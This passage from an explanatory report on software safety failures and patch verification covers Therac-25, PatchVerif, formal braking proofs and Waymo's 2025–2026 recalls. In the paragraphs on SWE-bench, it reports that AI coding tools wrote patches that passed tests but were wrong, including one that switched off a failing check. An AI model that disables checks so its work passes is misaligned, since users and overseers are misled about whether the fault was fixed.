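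The claim affected the next diagnosis. Technicians modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in early September 1985. That December, a patient there developed striped burns on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of AECL's letter, the staff had not suspected an overdose. AECL also told the staff its machine could not have caused the injury, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

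On 21 March 1986, a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a massive overdose while its screen showed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the message, failed, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical problem. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed a second patient. Both men died of their injuries.

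Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked through the second treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the failure depended on her typing speed. She had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up and corrected it to "e" for electrons, all within about eight seconds. With practice, Hager could produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it the next day until Hager told him to type faster.

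During those eight seconds, the software was setting the machine's magnets, and after the first part of that process it stopped detecting corrections. It had already chosen beam settings for X-rays. A separate program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, which no longer matched the beam settings. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the article, such race conditions were possible because the programs shared memory without proper synchronisation.

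### The second software fault

AECL was still negotiating the repairs with the FDA when a Therac-25 in Yakima overdosed another patient on 17 January 1987. This time the cause was a different software fault.

1. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, and then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment.
2. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times. On each pass, it added one to a stored number called Class3. Any value except zero meant that the software still had to check the turntable.
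3. Another program read Class3. If the number was not zero, this program checked the turntable and blocked the beam if the position was wrong. If the number was zero, it skipped the check.
4. Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass.
5. The operator gave the "set" command at just such a moment. Nothing blocked the beam, and the machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position.

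The patient, who had terminal cancer, should have received 86 rads in total. AECL's measurements suggested that he could have received 8,000 to 10,000 over two attempts. He died in April from complications related to the overdose.

A command that comes at a random moment has roughly a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the gap, so a tester who repeated the whole procedure 100 times would have about a two in three chance of never seeing the failure. A programmer who knew about Class3 could set it to 255 and produce the failure on the next pass. So whether a fault seems random depends partly on what the investigators know, as Hager had already found with typing speed.

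AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. This removes it completely, but would not have protected the patients in Tyler. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably also caused the Hamilton overdose. Leveson and Turner also think software was the likelier cause there, but conclude that nobody can determine which error was responsible.

### What the older interlocks had prevented

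The Tyler fault was also present in the Therac-20, an earlier machine some of whose software AECL had reused. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it, and then ran normally for months. After he heard about Tyler, he found that some of the students' unusual editing sequences triggered the same fault.

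No Therac-20 patient was hurt, because that machine had independent circuits that kept the beam off and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an unsafe action). AECL had left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A mistake that had blown fuses in Chicago could now kill a patient. The Therac-20's safe record was therefore poor evidence that its software was safe to reuse. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's later look back at the accidents, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

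### One root cause or a failure of control?

Root-cause analysis works backwards from a failure, asking why each event happened, until it reaches something whose removal would have prevented the rest. For the Yakima failure in 1987, the answer might be a one-byte counter. The method's great advantage is that engineers can test the answer by running the software with and without the suspected fault. A precise mechanism is also hard to deny. AECL had insisted that its machine could not overdose anyone, but it could hardly keep saying so once Hager could make the machine do it.

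Leveson and Turner objected to stopping there, writing that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake and that "there is always another software bug". They also wrote that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody planned for, rather than from coding errors. The Cruise dragging was one such accident.

Leveson went on to develop a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and a method for investigating them, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). In this approach, safety is a matter of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators each control something, and they rely on feedback to know what state it is in. Investigators map these relationships and ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time and still failed to prevent the harm. The facts that Leveson and Turner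 gathered can be arranged in this way:

| Who or what had control | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Block the beam when its settings did not match the turntable | It apparently had no check for a mismatch |
| The operator in Tyler | Stop after the first error | The screen showed too small a dose, and the sound and video links to the treatment room were not working |
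| AECL's managers | Warn other hospitals and add an independent position check | The company had no proper system for following up reports of accidents |
| The FDA | Intervene after the first overdose | Its rules required reports from manufacturers but not from hospitals |

A search for one coding error would miss why the operator pressed the key to proceed. The display showed that her patient had received about 3 per cent of the planned dose, because the radiation had overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors and they gave a low reading. Correcting only the cursor fault would have left that misleading display in place for the next failure.

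The usual objection to the broader method is that no patch can address its findings, such as a poor reporting culture. A company that has to return 500 robots to work by Monday needs something it can change by then. The findings are also harder to test. Investigators can't check whether more attentive managers at AECL in 1985 would have prevented the accidents, so they have to argue from documents and interviews, where hindsight makes every missed warning look obvious. The method also has no natural stopping point, since investigators can always consider another manager or regulator.

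These are good reasons to find the mechanism first, but weaker reasons to stop there, because many of the broader findings also lead to definite changes, even if those changes are not patches. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant, the Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer all asked AECL for an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and none of them needed to know about Class3 to do so. Such a device could well have prevented the overdose in January 1987, when the turntable was in the wrong place, but AECL had not installed one.

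AECL did not finish the broader remedy until more than two years after the Tyler accidents. Its final plan contained more than 20 changes, including a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse and the independent position sensor it had earlier declined to fit. An AECL manager reportedly told the FDA that the changes devised after Tyler would also have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, but nobody had installed them yet. Clinics had meanwhile kept treating patients under temporary instructions, and the American and Canadian authorities did not have AECL recommend that they stop routine use of the machine until February 1987.

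## How is the changed software checked?

Even when engineers have found the right cause, their patch may be wrong or may break something that used to work. The developers of ArduPilot, open-source software that steers drones, boats and small ground vehicles, changed the conditions that trigger an emergency stop on helicopters. After the patch, drones with several rotors kept their motors running when the user activated the emergency stop. *PatchVerif* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of developers not foreseeing how a change would affect a physical machine. The fault was in a part of the software unrelated to helicopters, so engineers need to work out what else a patch could affect before they test it.

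### Tracing the effects of a patch

Engineers call this work change impact analysis. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, makes it compulsory. Part 3 of the standard covers software, and The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, explains how to check that a company has followed it. A draft third edition from IEC (2025) keeps a separate clause on software modification. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

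1. Someone submits a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Nobody alters the released software until the right person has approved the request.
2. Engineers identify every module that the change affects, including modules whose own code stays the same, and list the tests and documents that need attention.
3. They return to the stage of development where the change belongs and redo the work from there.
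4. They check the changed modules again, then the affected ones, then the complete system.
5. They record what they changed, who did it and what the tests found.

The stage engineers return to can make a big difference. To fix a mistyped line, they only need to return to the coding. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it was designed to pull over after a side impact, so its engineers would have had to return to the requirements and ask what the car should do after a collision it can't interpret.

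The standard covers software that performs safety functions, and a robot's route planner may fall outside it, but the procedure is still a good model for any patch. Suppose, for example, that the scanner on the laboratory robot with the bad readings returns zero both when it receives no echo and when an object is too close to measure. The old software reacted to both as if something were touching the robot. The obvious patch, discarding the zeros, would let the robot steer properly around the chairs, but it would also stop the robot from reacting to a leg pressed against the scanner.

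If the robot also had the other programs listed here, the impact analysis might look like this:

| Program that reads the scan | Possible effect of the patch | Safety claim that relied on the scan | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Ignores very close objects | The robot turns away from anything within half a metre | Drive around chairs; place objects against the scanner |
| Speed control | Fails to slow down for the same objects | The robot slows down near people | Approach a dummy at several speeds |
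| Position estimate | Has fewer readings to compare with the map | The estimate is right to within 20 centimetres | Drive a route with measured marks on the floor |
| Map builder | Leaves gaps where it used to draw obstacles | The planner avoids areas the robot has not seen | Map a room that has a glass door |

An engineer can find these programs by searching the code for everything that reads the scan. Kim and colleagues point out that physical effects are harder to trace. For example, a code search would not show that a robot that no longer swerves reaches the next doorway faster and has less room to brake.

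The analysis is also useful after release. In an assessment template, The 61508 Association (2023) asks companies to justify each modification by referring to its impact analysis, and to keep master copies of released software for as long as it is in use. Without a copy of the old version, engineers can't restore it or compare it with the new one.

### Rerunning the old tests

Regression testing repeats tests that the previous version passed, to find out whether the patch has broken anything. Some regressions still reach the public. In 2025, a software release led Waymo's robotaxis to respond incorrectly to stopped school buses.

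The safest policy is to rerun every test, because a selection can leave out the one that would reveal a fault. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured the effect of running only some tests on patches that three AI tools had written for Python programs. The benchmark that scored the tools ran only the test files that human developers had edited when they fixed the same fault. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' test files, 7.8 per cent of the previously passing patches failed.

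Engineers can often run all of a Python program's tests overnight. A robot company whose tests need a robot, a room and two members of staff may have to use impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat. If the analysis misses an affected program, the company may not run that program's tests.

Even a complete set of old tests covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. ArduPilot's developers once patched a small ground vehicle that sped up regardless of what its operator wanted. The patch made it hold a constant speed even around corners, where it was supposed to slow down or stop to turn, so at high speeds it left its planned path. The standard test included a corner, but the vehicle took it at the default speed, which was low enough to get around without slowing. The developers noticed the problem about three months after they released the patch.

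That patch replaced one line of code, which told the vehicle where to get its target speed. Mistakes in such lines are common. Wang (2026), in *ADGFUZZ*, attributes 28 per cent of the faults in ArduPilot's ten-year history to incorrect assignment statements, which store a value. A one-line patch is easier to review than a long one, but it can change the robot's behaviour just as much.

### Replaying the incident

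Regression tests check that the robot can still do what it could do before the patch. To test the failure itself, engineers usually start by replaying the recorded incident through the patched software. The recording contains the real light, sensor noise and people, so the replay is excellent evidence up to the point where the patched robot would act differently.

Once the patched robot behaves differently from the robot in the recording, the recorded people still react to what the old robot did. Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a cycle lane at 3 metres a second, with a cyclist 6 metres behind it at the same speed. The patch makes the robot stop for a pedestrian it used to miss. In the replay, the cyclist continues at the recorded speed and rides through the robot within about three seconds. The test shows a collision that a real cyclist would probably have avoided by braking.

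A replay can also hide a collision, which is more dangerous. Perhaps the recorded pedestrian jumped back because the old robot kept coming. The patched robot slows down, but the pedestrian in the replay still jumps back, so the robot continues along a clear path. A real pedestrian who saw the robot slowing might have kept walking in front of it. If the patched software tends to speed up again too early, the replay would not expose the problem.

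Replay is therefore most useful when a patch changes little that other people would react to. Cruise's update to its collision software was such a patch. The car had already stopped when its software made it pull over, so a replay could be quite informative about that decision. It would be much less informative about a patch that made the car brake before the crossing, because nearby drivers might then have behaved differently.

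Engineers can replace the recorded people with simulated ones who respond to the robot. The result depends on how well the programmers have modelled people, because almost any patch will look safe if every simulated pedestrian gives way.

### Changing the details

A patch may work for one recorded incident but fail when the pedestrian walks a little faster or steps out from behind a van. Engineers therefore simulate variations of the incident, but they can't try them all. Kim and colleagues counted 198 environmental factors, such as terrain and temperature, in the simulators for ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source package for drones and ground vehicles. Even if each factor had only two settings, there would be about 4 × 10⁵⁹ combinations. The developers' tests mainly covered sensor failures.

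Kim and colleagues built PatchVerif to search for the combinations of commands, settings and environmental conditions most likely to expose a bad patch. It first identifies which of these are connected to the altered code. It then runs the old and new versions through simulated missions, repeatedly changing the missions to make the two versions behave as differently as possible. Finally, it compares them on mission time, battery use, position error, stability, and unexpected changes in the vehicle's internal state. A statistical classifier, trained on 80 faulty and 80 correct patches, estimates whether the differences indicate a fault.

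In a test on 80 faulty patches, the full program missed 7, but it missed 59 when the researchers removed the steps that select relevant inputs. Choosing relevant inputs is probably also essential when engineers design variations by hand, which is another reason to do the impact analysis first.

PatchVerif found a fault that tests varying only the weather or terrain could easily have missed. ArduPilot's developers had written a patch to stop a drone from climbing too high over steep ground. The patch subtracted a correction from the altitude each time the drone entered its terrain-following mode, but did not undo this when the drone left the mode. A single flight in the mode could look normal, but a drone that entered it several times aimed lower each time and eventually hit the ground.

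Another fault involved a containment patch that added circular geofences, which are zones on a map that the vehicle may not enter. One program treated an area near the fence as safe and planned a route through it. Another program treated part of that area as too close to the fence and reversed the vehicle out. The vehicle moved back and forth and never finished its mission. Because it stayed outside the forbidden zone, a test that checked only for boundary violations would have passed the patch.

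Engineers can compare versions to see that the robot behaves differently, but they still have to decide which behaviour is right. For example, a patch that makes a robot wait at a closed gate is supposed to lengthen its missions. One of PatchVerif's two false alarms concerned a patch that deliberately made a drone follow curved paths less accurately.

The other false alarm came from an error in the simulator. In simulation, the old software held a sailboat still against the current, while the patched version let it drift. A real sailboat without a motor would drift with either version. A simulator error could also make a bad patch look good. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot may stop at the doorway in every simulation but slide through it in the building.

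### Trials on the real robot

A trial on the real robot uses a real floor, motors, sensors and computer timing instead of simulated ones. Such trials are slow, and engineers should not use real pedestrians to test whether the robot will hit people. They can use dummies, but dummies don't behave like people, who may change their minds halfway across a road.

A trial's results also apply only to the robot tested. Kim and colleagues found 115 faulty patches in simulation and checked the code against a real flight controller, the small computer that flies a drone. They concluded that 74 of the faults could occur on it, while the other 41 depended on settings it did not use. A company that installs the same software on several models should therefore test each model, or at least each combination of settings the patch could affect.

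A trial, like a small staged release, can show that a patch makes ordinary driving worse, but it provides only weak evidence about very rare failures. It can also reveal differences between the real robot and the simulator. If the real robot needs half a metre more to stop than the simulated one, the engineers should correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

### How often fixes are wrong

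Incorrect fixes are common even in mature software with experienced developers. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users.

Fixes for concurrency faults, such as the race condition behind the Tyler overdoses, were incorrect most often, at 39 per cent. A common repair makes one program wait for another, but a mistake can leave each waiting for the other forever. Unfamiliarity with the code also seems to matter, since developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

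*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, also quotes a lower estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones. He estimated that roughly 7 per cent of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured programs. His figure covers only new defects, but a fix can also be incorrect because it leaves part of the old fault in place.

The fix for one regression can introduce another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied such sequences in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. If each patch independently had a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, a company that released ten patches a year would have about an 80 per cent chance of releasing at least one bad one that year (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

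As with operating systems, Kim and colleagues found many faulty patches in vehicle software. They randomly selected 1,000 recent patches whose code they could run in a simulator, half from ArduPilot and half from PX4. Their tool, PatchVerif, identified 115 faulty patches, and the researchers found six more by reading the patches, bringing the total to about 12 per cent. The developers had acknowledged 103 of the 115 by the time of publication, although five of those were problems in the simulators.

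The 1,000 patches included new features as well as repairs, so this is not an exact rate of failed repairs. Of the 115 faulty patches, 62 fixed one thing and broke another, three fixed only part of the problem, and 50 added a feature that damaged an existing one. In 77 cases the result was a crash into the ground. All of these patches were in the published software, so they had passed whatever review and testing the developers did at the time. A robot maker with stricter checks may do better, but it would need its own records to show that.

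AI-written patches can also pass their tests and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the developers' full test suite and also used a language model to write new tests that might distinguish an AI tool's patch from the human fix. They found differences in 29.6 per cent of the patches that had passed the benchmark. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them definitely wrong. From this they estimated that about 11 per cent of all the patches that passed were incorrect.

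One error would be particularly worrying in a robot. SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting valid points because one of its checks wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. The AI tool's patch turned off the check in the mode where the problem occurred. The library then accepted the valid points and passed the tests, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The human developer had instead corrected the check. The equivalent on a robot would be to stop false boundary alarms by turning off the alarm.

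The study covered three tools from around the beginning of 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the 11 per cent may be out of date. The tests have the same weakness whether a person or an AI writes the patch. The researchers could compare each AI-written patch with a human fix that they treated as correct. Engineers repairing a new robot failure have no such fix, so they can compare the patch only with the faulty version and their own idea of what the robot should do.

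### Proving that a robot will stop

Tests cover a limited number of situations, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many, as long as they fit its assumptions. The guide to IEC 61508-3 ranks evidence by rigour, with tests that rely on the engineer's judgement at the bottom, tests with measurable targets in the middle, and systematic reasoning such as formal proof at the top. The standard's informal advice is to seek the highest available rigour for the most critical safety functions.

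Formal verification means describing the system and the requirement in mathematical terms, then proving that the system always meets the requirement. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for a simple braking rule with a computer program that checks proofs. Under the rule, a robot may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest stationary obstacle is greater than

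v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Here v is the robot's speed, b is how quickly it can slow down, A is its greatest acceleration, and ε is the longest possible delay before its next decision. If the distance is shorter, the robot must brake or, if already stopped, stay where it is.

The same rule can keep a robot inside a boundary if the boundary takes the place of the obstacle. Suppose a small wheeled robot is driving straight towards a line it may not cross. The following numbers are invented:

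| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed at the moment of decision | 2 metres a second |
| Braking | Slows the robot by at least 2 metres a second, every second |
| Acceleration | Adds at most 1 metre a second, every second |
| Reaction delay | At most 0.25 seconds |
| Position error | At most 0.2 metres |

In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the full quarter of a second before it can react, travelling 0.53 metres and reaching 2.25 metres a second. Braking from that speed takes another 1.27 metres (2.25² ÷ 4), so the robot needs 1.80 metres in total, which matches the formula. Because the robot may be 0.2 metres closer to the line than its software estimates, the rule must require an estimated distance of at least 2 metres.

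This calculation covers one approach to the line. To cover every approach, the proof uses the fact that, however long the robot drives, it has more room than it needs to stop if it brakes immediately.

1. At the start, the robot is standing still inside the boundary. It needs no room to stop, so the statement is true.
2. If the robot accelerates, the rule has already made sure that there is enough room to accelerate until the next decision and then stop. The statement is therefore still true when that decision comes.
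3. If the robot brakes, every centimetre it travels takes a centimetre off the room it has left, but also takes at least a centimetre off the room it needs. The statement stays true.
4. The robot has no other way to move, so the statement is true after any number of decisions. A robot that always has room to stop before the line never reaches it.

The general proof also works for other speeds and for curved paths, which no set of test drives could cover completely. It is especially useful for patches because it does not depend on how the robot chooses its route. Engineers could replace the whole route planner, even with a learned policy, without redoing the proof, as long as the new software still obeyed the braking rule.

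Engineers would still have to show that the program on the robot follows the rule. The proof is about a mathematical model, and a programmer could type a plus sign instead of a minus when turning that model into code. The map also has to be right. If it shows the line a metre beyond its real position, the robot can obey the rule and still cross the real line.

A robot that never moves would also satisfy the proof. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their robot could reach its destination under certain conditions. Engineers should ask for similar evidence for any patch meant to contain a robot, because a patch that keeps the robot from leaving its charging bay will pass every boundary test.

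When people can move, the guarantee is weaker and the robot must keep further away from them. If someone may walk towards the same robot at up to 1.5 metres a second, Mitsch and colleagues' formula for moving obstacles requires a distance of about 4.1 metres instead of 2. It guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if the two collide. The robot might have stopped somewhere dangerous, such as the middle of a road, so the researchers also studied a stricter rule that leaves other road users enough room to stop.

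### A wet floor

Now suppose somebody mops the floor, so the robot's braking is only half as strong as the engineers assumed, and it slows by 1 metre a second every second instead of 2. The software still lets the robot accelerate when it appears to be just over 2 metres from the line, although the true distance may be only 1.8 metres. The robot travels 0.53 metres before it reacts, as before, but now needs 2.53 metres to brake. From 1.8 metres away, it stops almost 1.3 metres beyond the line.

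The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that each centimetre of braking takes at least a centimetre off the stopping distance. That was true on the dry floor. On the wet floor, each centimetre of braking takes off only half a centimetre, so the robot can run out of room before it stops. The engineers therefore have no guarantee for any run on that floor, although the robot might not cross the line on every run, since it might brake early for some other reason.

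The engineers could restore the guarantee by using the weaker braking in the formula. The robot would then have to start braking about 3.3 metres from the line at 2 metres a second, which might make it useless in a small room. Alternatively, it could keep the 2-metre distance and drive at no more than about 1.4 metres a second. The engineers could also limit the robot to dry floors, but then someone would have to notice the water and stop the robot.

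The first two remedies both depend on knowing the weakest braking that can occur. Soap, worn tyres or a slope might reduce braking further. Engineers cannot get the minimum braking from the proof, so they have to measure these effects.

Mitsch and colleagues also describe how to turn such proofs into monitors, programs that check whether the robot's behaviour still fits the model while it is running. A monitor could compare the robot's actual braking with the assumed value. On the wet floor, it would detect the difference only once the robot had started to brake. That might be too late to keep the robot behind this line but early enough to slow it before the next one.

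## Did the failures come back? Waymo's fixes of 2025 and 2026

Engineers can check a patch carefully, but they learn whether it works only when the robots return to ordinary use. Outsiders can follow this unusually well at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them within weeks. When it recalls them, it has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and what it changed. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, Waymo patched or restricted its cars after three kinds of failure. Each kind has since happened again, though not always for the same reason.

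Driving into a closed freeway lane is strictly a containment failure, because cones and signs mark the edge of the space where a car may drive. Driving onto a flooded road is similar, except that the boundary can appear within minutes and may be unmarked. Passing a stopped school bus fits the term least well of the three, because the car breaks a rule on a road it is allowed to use. However, Waymo documented its repair of the school bus failure best.

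### School buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off, other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation that October, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the extended stop sign.

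Waymo traced this kind of behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which most of its cars received in mid-September. Its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for the school bus.
2. One part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The August release changed how it does this.
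3. An older feature, meant to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, uses the new prediction and registers that the car is in the way.
4. The car drives on to clear the road, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older feature had been in the cars for some time without causing this behaviour, so this was a regression. It also shows why engineers trace the effects of a patch into modules whose own code hasn't changed. A short test might well have missed the fault, because the cars often stopped correctly but then moved off too early. In those cases, they would have passed a simulation that ended once they were stationary.

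Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a hotfix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first event Waymo later linked to the fault, and police or school authorities had issued 12 citations. Waymo's chronology lists no interim restriction during those weeks, such as keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

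The hotfix made staying put for a school bus with active signals a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This is probably a more reliable fix than correcting the predictions alone, because the car should stay where it is even if a prediction is wrong. But it can help only if the software detects both the school bus ahead and its active signals.

The fix could not have been expected to end all such incidents, either. Waymo wrote that the rate had increased, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed school buses before the August release, for other reasons. Removing the regression would bring back the earlier rate, which may not have been zero. The release containing the fix also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

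A week after the rollout finished, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses and wanted the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had developed or installed a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall. Her questions suggest the regulator did not yet know that the whole fleet already had the hotfix. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December.

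### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. Waymo's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the car without steering it, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

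There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report does not explain why the assistant got it wrong.

The hotfix seems not to have been at fault here. The car stayed stopped until the person in Michigan gave it a wrong answer, and then it acted on that answer. If an engineer replayed the recording through the patched software with the same answer, the car would presumably pass the bus again. After the Cruise crash, Koopman argued that the car should have waited for its remote operators before moving. The car in Austin did wait for a human, but waiting helps only if the human answers correctly.

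The software was also partly at fault. It needed human help because it could not settle the matter from its cameras, even in clear weather and daylight. It also let a one-word answer from one person override a stop. Waymo could have required a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Some cars would then wait behind parked buses that have no passengers, but that is a minor drawback on most streets.

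Two days later, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB is investigating that case too.

### More incidents after the hotfix than before

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote in the notice that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The query was still open in early December.

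The number of incidents depends on how much the cars drove, so we can't conclude from the count alone that the hotfix failed or made matters worse. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, so they covered roughly 18 million miles with that release. The company's total passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* gives it as 271.3 million in November 2026. The cars have therefore driven roughly 130 million miles since the hotfix. If the hotfix had changed nothing,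 about seven in eight incidents would have come after it. A majority of incidents after the hotfix could mean 55 per cent, which would be a large improvement per mile, or 95 per cent, which would be a deterioration.

Even this comparison is unreliable, because NHTSA did not publish the number of incidents or the date of the last one. If its list ended in January 2026, the periods before and after the hotfix would be about equally long, and a majority of incidents after the hotfix would look much worse. Miles are also an imperfect measure, because a car can make this mistake only when it meets a stopped school bus, which rarely happens at night or in August. Reporting may have changed as well. The Austin bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and a school district that starts looking for Waymo cars in such recordings will find more of them.

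None of this shows that the hotfix worked. Waymo meant its cars to stay stopped for school buses, and after 17 November some did not. A good rate would mean such failures were rarer but would not show why they happened, and NHTSA has also asked for the causes.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in.

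Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The sensors had therefore detected the water, at least on 20 April, and the fault was in how the car responded.

Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain that same day, acting much faster than it had with the school buses. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It recalled 3,791 cars on this basis and told NHTSA that it was still working on the final remedy.

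A restriction of this kind leaves the fault in place. The car will still slow and drive into the water if it meets any, so someone has to know that a road is likely to flood before the car arrives. The restriction can miss a road that has never flooded before, a storm that arrives ahead of its forecast, or a burst water main on a dry day.

The second of these apparently happened a month later. On 20 May, Waymo cars reportedly entered floodwater in Atlanta before there was any flood alert. In November, cars reportedly got stuck in San Francisco as well. That case is harder to classify, because the recall concerned faster roads and many city streets have lower speed limits. If those cars were on slow streets, they may have had a problem that the recall didn't describe.

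The obvious final remedy would be to make the car stop whenever it detects water it may not be able to cross. Waymo has not explained why this is taking so long. A plausible reason is that a wet road can reflect the sky and look much like a flooded one, and a car that stops for every large puddle on a 40-mile-an-hour road is likely to get hit from behind. The engineers need a better estimate of depth, or a safe way for the car to turn around, before they can make it stop more readily.

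When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy by early December 2026, more than seven months after the first event.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed parts of freeways at least 24 times in 2026. The company made changes after each of the first three groups of entries listed below, but cars entered closed lanes again each time. After the fourth group, it took its driverless cars off all freeways.

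| Dates in 2026 | Known entries | What the cars did | Latest change beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Passed signs closing the ramps in Phoenix | None on record |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Operational measures after the April entries |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles | June software remedy |
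| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed by cones | Narrower operating domain from 6 November |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, the cars failed to recognise the signs for planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to give the cars better information about closures and improve how they responded. It had lifted at least part of that restriction by 18 May, when seven cars in the Bay Area went between the cones while driving in a lane next to a closed one.

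Waymo said that in the May entries the cars had put too much weight on avoiding another hazard, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These would be quite different faults, though they would look the same to an onlooker. In the first case, a car might detect a slow lorry ahead and use the empty closed lane to get around it. In the second, it would detect the cones but not treat them as the edge of a closure.

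This time Waymo stopped its freeway driving until it could find the causes. The new software was supposed to address both causes by recognising construction zones more often and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it might be inside a construction zone, and Waymo arranged for remote assistants to do more for a car that had entered one. Those last two measures limit the harm after a car has crossed the cones, so Waymo evidently did not expect the software to prevent every entry.

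The company installed the software between 16 and 29 June. It reported that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but passengers seem to have waited about another month. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted article, gives 29 July for Phoenix, the first city. Waymo may have spent the weeks in between driving without paying passengers, which would have been a sensible way to stage the release, but it did not specify in its filing who was in the cars.

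### The autumn entries

Waymo told NHTSA that eight cars had entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company narrowed its cars' operating domain to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

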